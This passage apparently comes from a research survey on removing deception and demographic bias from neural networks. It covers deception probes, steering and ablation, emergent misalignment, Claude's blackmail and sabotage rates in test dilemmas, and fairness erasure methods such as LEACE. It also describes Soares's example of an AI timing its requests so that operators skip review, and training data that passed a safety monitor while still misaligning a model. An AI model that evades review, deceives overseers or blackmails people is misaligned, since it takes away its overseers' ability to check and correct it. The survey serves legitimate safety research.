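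Soares illustrates this with an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Long, unusual instructions take longer to start because the operators stop to review them. Training has made the AI drop any thought about avoiding review, so it treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle. It restates the problem as an abstract graph, with a point for each operator and a weight for how carefully that operator checks. A general search method then produces a plan to send a dozen small requests first and submit the long one on a particular weekday. The plan evades review, but no step triggered the mechanism that training had installed to stop such thoughts. Extending that mechanism to abstract graphs might make the AI worse at playing strategy games or routing network traffic.

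Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't claim the problem is unsolvable. A reader of his draft asked why the AI would turn to a graph search rather than something more mundane, and Soares agreed that this needed more explanation.

His conclusion follows almost by logic for the capacity to deceive. A network that can represent the battery's true life, predict what a customer would believe after each possible statement, and choose statements by their predicted effects has everything it needs to mislead the customer. Because the capacity follows from these three abilities, no edit can remove it and keep all three intact.

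The argument is weaker for the disposition to deceive. A network can use the same three abilities to choose the statement that best informs the customer, and its choice depends on its objectives. The argument's first step assumes that deception would advance those objectives and that the network has no strong competing aim of being honest. Soares lists changing these objectives as one of two ways to avoid the problem. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has the same limit, since it shows that competent agents must model their environment but not which goals they pursue.

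Soares also warns that success with weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Researchers could test this by taking several models of increasing ability, training each one not to evade review, and then giving them the same problem in unfamiliar abstract forms. It would strongly support his argument if the stronger models evaded review more often in the abstract versions.

### A description that may match no single part

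Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith raised a different difficulty in 2025. Researchers who hope to find deception inside a network are relying on a link between two kinds of description, and nobody has established that link:

1. Calling a system strategically deceptive attributes beliefs to it, about the consequences of its actions and about what other people think. The system must also act differently when those beliefs change. A model that always says the sky is green because of its training doesn't qualify.
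2. Interpretability research describes the computations that produce a network's behaviour.
3. An intentional state, such as a belief or a decision, sometimes corresponds to one internal variable. The refusal direction is a plausible example.
4. Other states may correspond to a combination of simpler ones, to several redundant mechanisms, or to no identifiable part. A chess program that searches through possible moves knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from the whole search.
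5. There isn't enough evidence to assume that deception works like refusal rather than like the chess program's knowledge.
6. Researchers could therefore understand many of the network's parts and still be unable to tell whether it was deceiving anyone.

If deception resembles the chess program's knowledge, a developer has no component to cut out. Angelou and Smith suggest studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires, including models of the world, the self and the user, the long-term pursuit of goals, and reasoning that overseers can't see. This might help a developer build a detector, but it is less useful for removing deception, because the developer would want to keep most of these abilities.

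One critic replied that the argument risks dismissing methods that are useful but imperfect. The critic noted that a decision to refuse is also an intentional state, and researchers have found a useful representation of it. Even knowing which half of the network implements a state would help. Smith largely agreed, and said he was arguing against the assumption that a simple correspondence will always exist. He also thought that researchers might be able to train a classifier on examples of one undesirable behaviour without solving the problem first.

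The critic also cited evidence that models represent whether a statement is true separately from the decision to lie about it. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* induced 20 conversational models to lie knowingly and found three successive stages in their activations. The layers and attention heads that caused the lying were in the third stage, and steering activations reduced lying effectively only in that stage. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) found a related separation in Llama 3.1. True answers, honest mistakes and lies produced different activations, and the mistakes were generally closer to the true answers than the lies were.

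If this holds widely, a developer might be able to change the decision to lie without damaging the model's knowledge of the truth. Smith doubts that it does. A model may clearly represent that Paris is in France but not clearly represent whether a safeguard is adequate. It could also tell users things they want to hear without representing whether those things are true.

### Detecting deception with linear probes

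A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, built the best-known probes for deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their work with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to distinguish between the two instructions. They then tested it on other situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading.

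Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it rates a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Huan and colleagues report AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes, which caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probes were trained on instructed deception, but nobody tells the model to lie about the insider trading, so the result is good evidence that the two kinds of deception have something in common.

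The probe also reacts to things other than deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues trained one with the same instructions on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt explicitly asks for lies, but 0.374 on one where the model can answer correctly and is under pressure to lie. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the probe flags the model when it plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admits that the company knew about a software fault. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to the model breaking with its role, which in this case means telling the truth.

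They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and trained a probe for each. Averaged over ten datasets, the original probe had an AUC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. However, when they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

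The types of deception overlap a great deal. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. On test data written for a particular type, the matching probe ranked in the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. Deception in this model seems to involve more than one direction but far fewer than 16, so an edit that removes one direction would probably miss some types.

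Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give a further reason to distrust a probe's direction as a target for removal. They trained a probe on role-played deception in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They then searched the role-play data for a small set of directions that would carry over to each new setting. With about 14 directions, the AUC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, though the search needed labelled examples of sandbagging.

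Most of the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did not carry over. They seemed to encode surface features of the role-play. Ablating the original probe's direction might therefore damage role-play and leave much of the deception in place. Yoo and Skapars haven't tested this, since they read activations but did not change them.

### A signature shared across models

A probe can't tell us much about lying if it merely detects wrong answers. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate the two by fine-tuning small GPT-2 models in different ways. One model learned the right answers, but also learned to give wrong ones when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Another learned only the wrong answers, so its fine-tuning gave it no truth to hide. Nyoma compared their activations using a measure called residual rank:

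residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The singular values σ measure how far the activations spread along perpendicular directions. The residual rank is the fraction of the total that the eight largest values leave unaccounted for. It was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the other model, and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma interprets the higher figure as a sign of conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

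The measure also rose for every fact tested when three larger chat models lied about facts they knew. In most cases, the models were told to lie. In a bluffing game, two of the models had to make the user believe something false to win, and they invented the falsehoods themselves. This is closer to goal-directed deception, but the prompt still asked for deception. When Nyoma applied only social pressure, one model gave in on 1 of 27 facts.

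Prompt length is a serious worry, because residual rank tends to rise with longer prompts and the lying prompts were longer. For one model, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, and the lies still scored higher on all 20 facts. But the padding was a repeated word, which probably adds less variety to the activations than the same amount of ordinary text. A control with varied padding would be much more convincing.

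Nyoma also tested whether probes transfer between model families, whose activations aren't directly comparable. To make them comparable, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one family then detected lies in another with an average AUC of 0.933, or 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lie also changed. With prompt lengths matched, transfer still worked between two of the families but collapsed for pairs involving the third, Phi-3. The results are therefore some evidence of a shared signature, but only weak evidence that it is universal.

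Finding the signature didn't provide a way to control lying. Nyoma added the deception direction to the activations for eight honest answers and subtracted it for eight lies. Adding it never produced a coherent lie, and subtracting it never made the model answer truthfully. Adding it had seemed to work every time by a looser standard, because the model stopped giving the right answer, but it wrote nonsense instead.

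### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two settings directly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every prompt contained a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate, or to leave the fact out. Others only gave it an incentive to mislead, and another language model judged whether it had done so. The table shows how accurately probes told honest responses from deceptive ones, where guessing would score 50%:

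| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Probes that also classified the type of deception generalised well in only one direction. One trained on spontaneous examples recognised at least 92% of instructed fabrications and omissions, but one trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on instructed examples may partly detect the instruction, which spontaneous deception lacks.

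The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. This overlap is substantial, but ablating the instructed direction would still leave 73% of the spontaneous direction's squared length for fabrication and 81% for omission.

Luikham then subtracted deception directions from the activations while the model wrote. The scores below are the judge's ratings of deception, from 0 to 100:

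| Prompt | Unchanged model | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Incentive to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instruction to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instruction to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Steering reduced both kinds of deception, so Nyoma's failure to steer smaller models looks like a failure of the method. Part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In the few cases where the model fabricated spontaneously, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the responses honest, but random directions did the same for 35%.

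The best place to detect deception was also different from the best place to change it. A probe at the last token of the prompt could barely detect spontaneous deception (53% accuracy), yet directions taken from that position worked best for steering. A developer who edits wherever a probe is most accurate may therefore choose the wrong place.

Luikham checked that the steered text stayed coherent, but that doesn't show whether the model kept the abilities closest to omission, such as leaving things out of a summary or protecting a customer's private details. The judge itself sometimes counted an answer as an omission because it lacked details that the user didn't need.

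### Switching off the heads used for lying

Huan and colleagues came closest to removing a component. They told an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to lie about simple facts, then searched for the attention heads whose ablation reduced lying most. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the rate of false answers to the model's ordinary error rate. In a longer example with 20 heads switched off, the model correctly described the founder of Amazon despite being asked for made-up answers.

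This result suggests a separable component, but it may not be a component for lying. The experiment measures lying as the rate of false answers after an instruction to lie, so a model that doesn't process the instruction counts as honest. Huan and colleagues also found that blocking the flow of information from words such as "lie" and "deceive" disrupted the lying. The 12 heads may only help carry an unusual instruction to where the model composes its answer. To test this, an evaluator could ask the ablated model to answer as a character who believes the Earth is flat. If it failed at that too, the ablation would have removed some of its ability to play a role.

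For deception in pursuit of a goal, the team used steering instead. A model with instructions that rewarded sales played a salesperson in three rounds of conversation with a simulated buyer. Steering the model towards honesty generally lowered its sales, but it still sold more than an equally honest model whose prompt alone had been changed. The same kind of steering lowered accuracy on MMLU from 61.3% to 59.7%. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may share neurons with creative and hypothetical thinking, which MMLU hardly tests.

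The ablation and steering experiments don't show what would happen after further training. The one retraining result on deception described earlier is discouraging, because the edited model did not become deceptive after training on ten deceptive examples but did after 25.

### How dispositions spread during training

Retraining tests are hard to interpret for deception because a disposition trained in one setting can spread to others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The talk *Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the prompts asked for it. So the code alone can't be the cause, and the model seems to have learned something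 about how it treats the user. It also still refused most harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the effect under a wider range of conditions. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the paper identified features for a "misaligned persona" that predict and causally control the behaviour. This is evidence that bad dispositions can have an identifiable internal part, at least when fine-tuning has just produced them.

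Narrow misbehaviour can be separated from general misbehaviour, even though training a model on the first tends to produce the second, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to misbehave only in the narrow domain by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Ordinary training favours general misbehaviour because it fits the data with lower error and is more robust to disturbance. The spread is therefore a strong tendency of training, which a developer can counteract.

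Because of this tendency, an evaluator who retrains an edited model on deceptive examples also needs to retrain a model without the disposition for comparison. Filtering training data can't reliably produce such a model. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned.

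Good dispositions can spread too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of further training:

| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
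| The same, with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or lower |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model never has to act. Training on this data still matched the effect of 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on examples that resembled the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits, so a developer who relied on that score would have overestimated the change. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

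In a sample of its reasoning, the retrained model lists blackmail among its options, works out how the threat would operate, and rejects it as unethical. Retraining left the capacity for blackmail in place but made the disposition to use it much weaker. This is the main reason to doubt that Soares's argument rules out honest systems, although the evidence comes from models whose reasoning people can still read and check.

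Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's values survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But they chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so they weren't trying to bring the misbehaviour back. They also warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic similarly cautions that when AI agents designed such training in one project, it may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still describing serious misbehaviour in simulations covering leading models from six developers.

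### Verdicts for each kind of deception

These results support different findings for each target, and a further one for the systems Soares has in mind:

| Target | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | Probably separable from answering factual questions in the models tested. Separability from role-play and fiction is unknown. | Tests of the ablated model on other unusual instructions |
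| Deceiving towards a goal | Undecided. Steering and training reduce it, but nobody has shown that it is gone or that every neighbouring ability survives. | Retraining an edited model alongside one that never had the disposition |
| Capacity to deceive | Inseparable from the task, if the network must know the truth, predict people's beliefs and choose actions by their effects. | A specification that gives up part of one of these abilities |
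| Deceptive results from general reasoning in much more capable systems | Undecided, and dependent on the system's objectives. | Tests with unfamiliar, abstract versions of the same temptation |

A model that cannot deceive would therefore lack some of the abilities of a useful assistant. Developers can still coherently aim for a model that has those abilities but does not deceive. Particular methods have so far failed to remove the disposition to deceive, but this does not mean that a capable model must have it.

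## Working through demographic bias

A developer who wants to remove gender bias from a network that screens job applicants could mean any of three things:

- The network *represents* gender, so a classifier can read an applicant's gender from the activations.
- The network *knows about* gender, for example that most nurses are women.
- Gender *influences* the decision, so an applicant's chances change if only the gender changes.

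A network discriminates by gender only if gender influences its decisions, and that influence can be removed while the network still represents gender. Suppose a network represents each applicant by two numbers, q for qualification and g for gender, where g is 1 for men and −1 for women. It scores applicants by q + 0.2g, so a man and a woman with q = 1 score 1.2 and 0.8. If the developer changes the 0.2 to 0, both score 1. The network still represents gender perfectly and can use g to address a letter correctly.

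Some influence of group membership is also legitimate. A haemoglobin level that is normal for a woman can be low for a man, so a network that ignored sex would misread some blood tests. The specification therefore has to define which decisions group membership may affect.

Many researchers have nevertheless tried to remove the representation, because a network can't use information it doesn't have. Their methods often remove less than they seem to.

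### Removing one direction after another

Early work studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers took the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" as the gender direction and removed it from words that should be neutral. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information remained. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and used an algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

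Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with *iterative nullspace projection*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than chance.

After 35 rounds of removing learned directions from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small nonlinear network could recover gender from the fully edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

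### Making the group averages equal

If men and women have the same average activations, the weighted sum that a linear classifier relies on also has the same average for both. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, which means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected error than one that gives everyone the same prediction, under any convex measure of error.

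For two groups, their method changes each activation x to

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Here δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The ablation used for refusal also subtracts a multiple of δ and makes the averages equal. LEACE uses the multiple that changes the activations least on average. It removes one direction, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model.

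Two groups can have the same average activations and still be perfectly distinguishable. Suppose the men's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in four image models. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, treating one attribute in each pair as sensitive. On new images, linear classifiers detected the sensitive attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but nonlinear ones reached 0.86 to 0.90.

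### Why a gap can return after erasure

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies, using a classifier that predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the difference between genders, within the same profession, in how often the classifier identified that profession correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They then refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, which is a very mild relearning test. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

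This can happen because LEACE equalises women's and men's averages over the whole dataset, not within each profession. Suppose 60% of the women and 30% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and a linear score for nursing is one point higher for nurses than for others. Women's average score would then be 0.3 points higher than men's because more of them are nurses. If an edit makes the averages equal and keeps the one-point difference in both groups, female nurses must score 0.3 points lower than male nurses.

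This shift can reduce bias in a classifier that exaggerates the link between women and nursing, which may be why the gap fell at first. But it would create bias in a classifier that judged male and female nurses equally. He and colleagues prove that whenever the group and the correct answer are statistically associated, no representation can have equal group averages both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that on the biographies, most erasure methods pass the linear test overall, but gender remains easy to detect among people with the same task label.

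### Race and treatment in medical images

Gichoya et al. reported in 2022 that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. He et al. cite later work showing that general-purpose chest X-ray models also encode protected characteristics.

A network can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray without using it to make a diagnosis, but testing whether it uses race is harder here than in hiring. An evaluator can change only the name on a job application, but nobody can change only the patient's race in an X-ray. The evaluator has to compare different patients who have the same diagnosis.

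He and colleagues made this kind of comparison for treatment history instead of race. They used 19,237 chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the diagnosis. The attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. A network can therefore learn to look for the tube, which is useless for finding untreated patients.

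The researchers compared LEACE with a version that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The figures are AUCs:

| What a classifier detects | Original embeddings | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

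Ordinary LEACE badly damaged the linear classifier. As expected from the nursing example, treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. The version applied within each diagnosis avoided about three quarters of this loss and hid the tube about as well, so a large part of the original loss was a failure of the method. Neither version hid the tube completely. The estimates for patients without a collapsed lung are uncertain because only 170 images show a tube but no collapsed lung.

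A third method, which other researchers had proposed for removing protected features from X-ray embeddings, made the tube easier to detect. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, it raised the AUC of a nonlinear classifier for the tube by 0.07 to 0.14. If race and the diagnosis were strongly associated, a developer who used this method to hide race could instead make the embeddings reveal more about it.

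### Nonlinear erasure

Two recent methods are designed to remove nonlinear information as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a nonlinear classifier could recover gender even after earlier nonlinear erasure methods. Their method transforms the embeddings in many small steps. Each step reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence on gender and is meant to preserve other information.

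*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) takes a simpler approach. An encoder turns each embedding into a code, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from the code and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. A penalty during training discourages any statistical dependence between the code and gender.

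On the BERT biographies, a nonlinear classifier could then predict gender with about 56% accuracy, while always guessing "male" would score about 54%. Accuracy on profession was about 74%, compared with 56% and 61% for two versions of Obliviator at a similar level of erasure. These results come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse. Erasure was less complete on embeddings from a Llama model, where gender accuracy was still about 63%.

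The method's guarantees assume that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, which is rarely true. Simai and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with three hidden features and a group label with four values. They gradually increased the label's dependence on one feature and kept the other two unrelated to it. After erasure, a nonlinear classifier predicted the group no better than chance, however strong the dependence was. The two unrelated features stayed almost perfectly recoverable. The related feature degraded gradually as the dependence grew, though most of it survived when the dependence was moderate.

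We should expect this from the general limits on erasure, since information that reveals the group can't be both removed and kept. The simulation is cleaner than any real case because the researchers knew which feature was tied to the group. There may also be a limit to what anyone can verify. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting a concept against every nonlinear classifier is computationally intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, because the information could be hidden as if encrypted.

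### Proxies

A *proxy* is a feature that predicts group membership, such as a postcode. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group live in the north of a city, compared with 20% in another group. A lender that approves everyone in the north and nobody else will approve 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, even if it has no record of anyone's group. If the lender deletes the postcode, a network may infer it from the applicant's school or employer.

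The postcode may also contain information that the lender has good reason to use, such as flood risk. The postcode is then like the tied feature in the simulation, so the harm from erasing the group depends on how strongly group and postcode are associated in the data.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured this cost in a network that judges whether tweets are happy or sad. They used dialect as a stand-in for race, and always included equal numbers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They varied only how the dialects were divided between happy and sad tweets:

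| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before and after erasure | Gap between dialects before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by one percentage point when the division was even and by 17 when it was most uneven. The task was the same in every row, so most of the 17-point drop must come from how the researchers composed the data rather than from what judging sentiment requires. Part of the drop occurs because the network can no longer use dialect as a clue. But the final accuracy of 67% is well below the 75% in the first row, which suggests that the edit also removed some real information about sentiment.

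### What equal selection rates must cost

Even a perfect method can't avoid some tradeoffs. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members for whom the correct answer is yes, such as the share who would repay a loan. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that if a classifier selects the same share of two groups, its error rates on those groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

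The proof is short. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and the lender approves a share s of each. If s is below 0.6, the lender must refuse at least 0.6 − s of group A wrongly. If s is above 0.3, it must approve at least s − 0.3 of group B wrongly. In general, with e for a group's error rate,

e(A) + e(B) ≥ |s − 0.6| + |s − 0.3| ≥ 0.3

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 15% or more. The lender can divide the errors equally by approving 45% of each group. If it approves 60% of each, it can judge everyone in group A correctly, but at least 30% of group B will receive loans that they won't repay. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may not notice this difference between the groups. If group A makes up 90% of applicants, the overall error rate can be as low as 3%, with every error in group B.

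Allowing selection rates to differ lowers the bound on error. If the specification allows a difference of 10 percentage points, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2. The bound disappears if the developer requires equal error rates instead of equal selection rates, since a perfect classifier has an error rate of zero in both groups.

Other combinations of requirements can conflict too. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova about imperfect classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. Suppose a lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. With the same base rates as before, about 86% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, but only 63% in group B. When base rates differ, no imperfect classifier can give both groups the same approval rates for repayers and non-repayers and also the same repayment rate among approved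 applicants.

### When the records are biased

The bound uses the base rates recorded in the data, which may be wrong. Suppose the labels record whether past managers rated employees as good, and 60% of the people in both groups really were good. The managers gave poor ratings to half of the good employees in group B, so the recorded base rates are 60% for group A and 30% for group B. A classifier that correctly identified every employee would select 60% of both groups. The records would show a 30% error rate in group B, although the real error rate would be zero.

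In this case, the dependence on group is inseparable only from the recorded data. Equalising the selection rates may not correct it, because the network also has to select the right people in group B. If the managers underrated good employees at random, a network trained on the records can still rank good employees above poor ones, so a lower cut-off for group B would find them. But if the managers underrated graduates of a particular college, the network will have learned that the college is a bad sign. Lowering the cut-off could then bring in weaker candidates from elsewhere before good candidates from that college.

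The developer can't tell from the records alone which situation applies, or whether the base rates really differ. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the old decisions, such as work samples marked by people who don't know the employee's group. Lending has a further difficulty, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Hiring decisions by language models

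Tests of hiring bias often avoid the base-rate problem by giving a network the same résumé under different names. Qualifications are then identical in both groups, so the base rates are equal and Zhao and Gordon's bound allows equal treatment without any loss of accuracy.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this design to test language models that decide whether to interview an applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned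 race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name changed the decision.

The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They used a separate, artificial dataset to compute one difference-of-means direction for race and another for gender. At every layer and for every token, they set the activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, rather than ablating the direction. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in all cases, and usually below one.

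The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black university or a mostly White one. Since the directions came from data with explicit signs of race, this is good evidence that the model was inferring race from the university and that the edit blocked at least some of the effect of that inference. The edit could also have removed some of the influence of legitimate factors, such as the university's academic reputation.

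MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 in two sizes of Gemma 3. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, which was a failure of the method.

Karvonen and Marks aimed to change decisions, not to erase all information about race and gender. Their edit sets only one direction per attribute at each layer, so a nonlinear classifier could probably still recover both attributes from the activations. If so, the edit removed the attributes' influence on decisions but left their representation in place. They didn't test the abilities most closely related to race and gender, such as keeping track of who is who in a story or interpreting a blood test by the patient's sex. They also tested only two races and two genders, and didn't retrain the edited models to see whether the bias returned.

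### The task or the records?

The effect of changing only the name on an application looks separable in these four models, though retraining could change that. Correct hiring decisions don't depend on the name, so there is no reason to expect its effect to be inseparable from the task.

Group membership is inseparable from the task when the correct answer depends on it, as with haemoglobin. Unequal selection rates are inseparable from the task when the true base rates differ between groups and the specification requires error rates that add up to less than that difference. The developer then has to accept either more errors or unequal selection rates.

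If the difference comes from biased labels or the data collection method, a failed removal is much weaker evidence that the bias is inseparable. The right comparison is then with a network trained on corrected labels or more balanced data. In a small example, Ravfogel and colleagues used evenly divided tweets, and erasing dialect from the network trained on them barely reduced its performance.

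## Choosing a mitigation when the property cannot be separated

Suppose a developer has tried several unlike methods on a network that knows hazardous virology, and each one either hid the knowledge or ruined ordinary biology. The developer still has to decide whether to release the network, and in what form. There is a simple argument that the failed removals should settle this:

1. Anyone who holds a network's weights can train it further.
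2. Further training undoes edits that only suppress a property.
3. If nobody can remove the property from the network, every edit only suppresses it.
4. Restoring the property would lead to serious harm.
5. The developer must therefore train a new network without the property, keep the weights private and restrict who uses the model, or withhold it.

The argument is mainly about *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien says he is interested in filtering because developers mostly suppress unsafe knowledge after training, which bad actors can easily undo by fine-tuning.

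### Where the argument holds

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train them further, and nobody can recall the copies. But most people who use the leading models never have access to the weights. They send text to a company's servers, and the company can inspect the text, refuse the request or close the account. For models served this way, this concern applies only if someone steals the weights.

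Further training undoes most suppression. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently defeated existing techniques for making open models resist tampering. Some newer edits hold up much better, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues that left little to recover on held-out facts. However, further training can teach a subject even to a network that never knew it. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even from models trained on filtered data, if the attacker has much more text or compute than in their tests. So removal makes a property harder to restore but doesn't prevent it from being restored.

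One failed method is not enough to show that the property cannot be removed. Whether it can be removed always depends on the tolerances, such as how much other capability the developer can accept losing. A company that sells a legal assistant could remove all virology knowledge, hazardous and harmless, without losing customers. Making a narrower product is therefore another option, which is missing from the argument.

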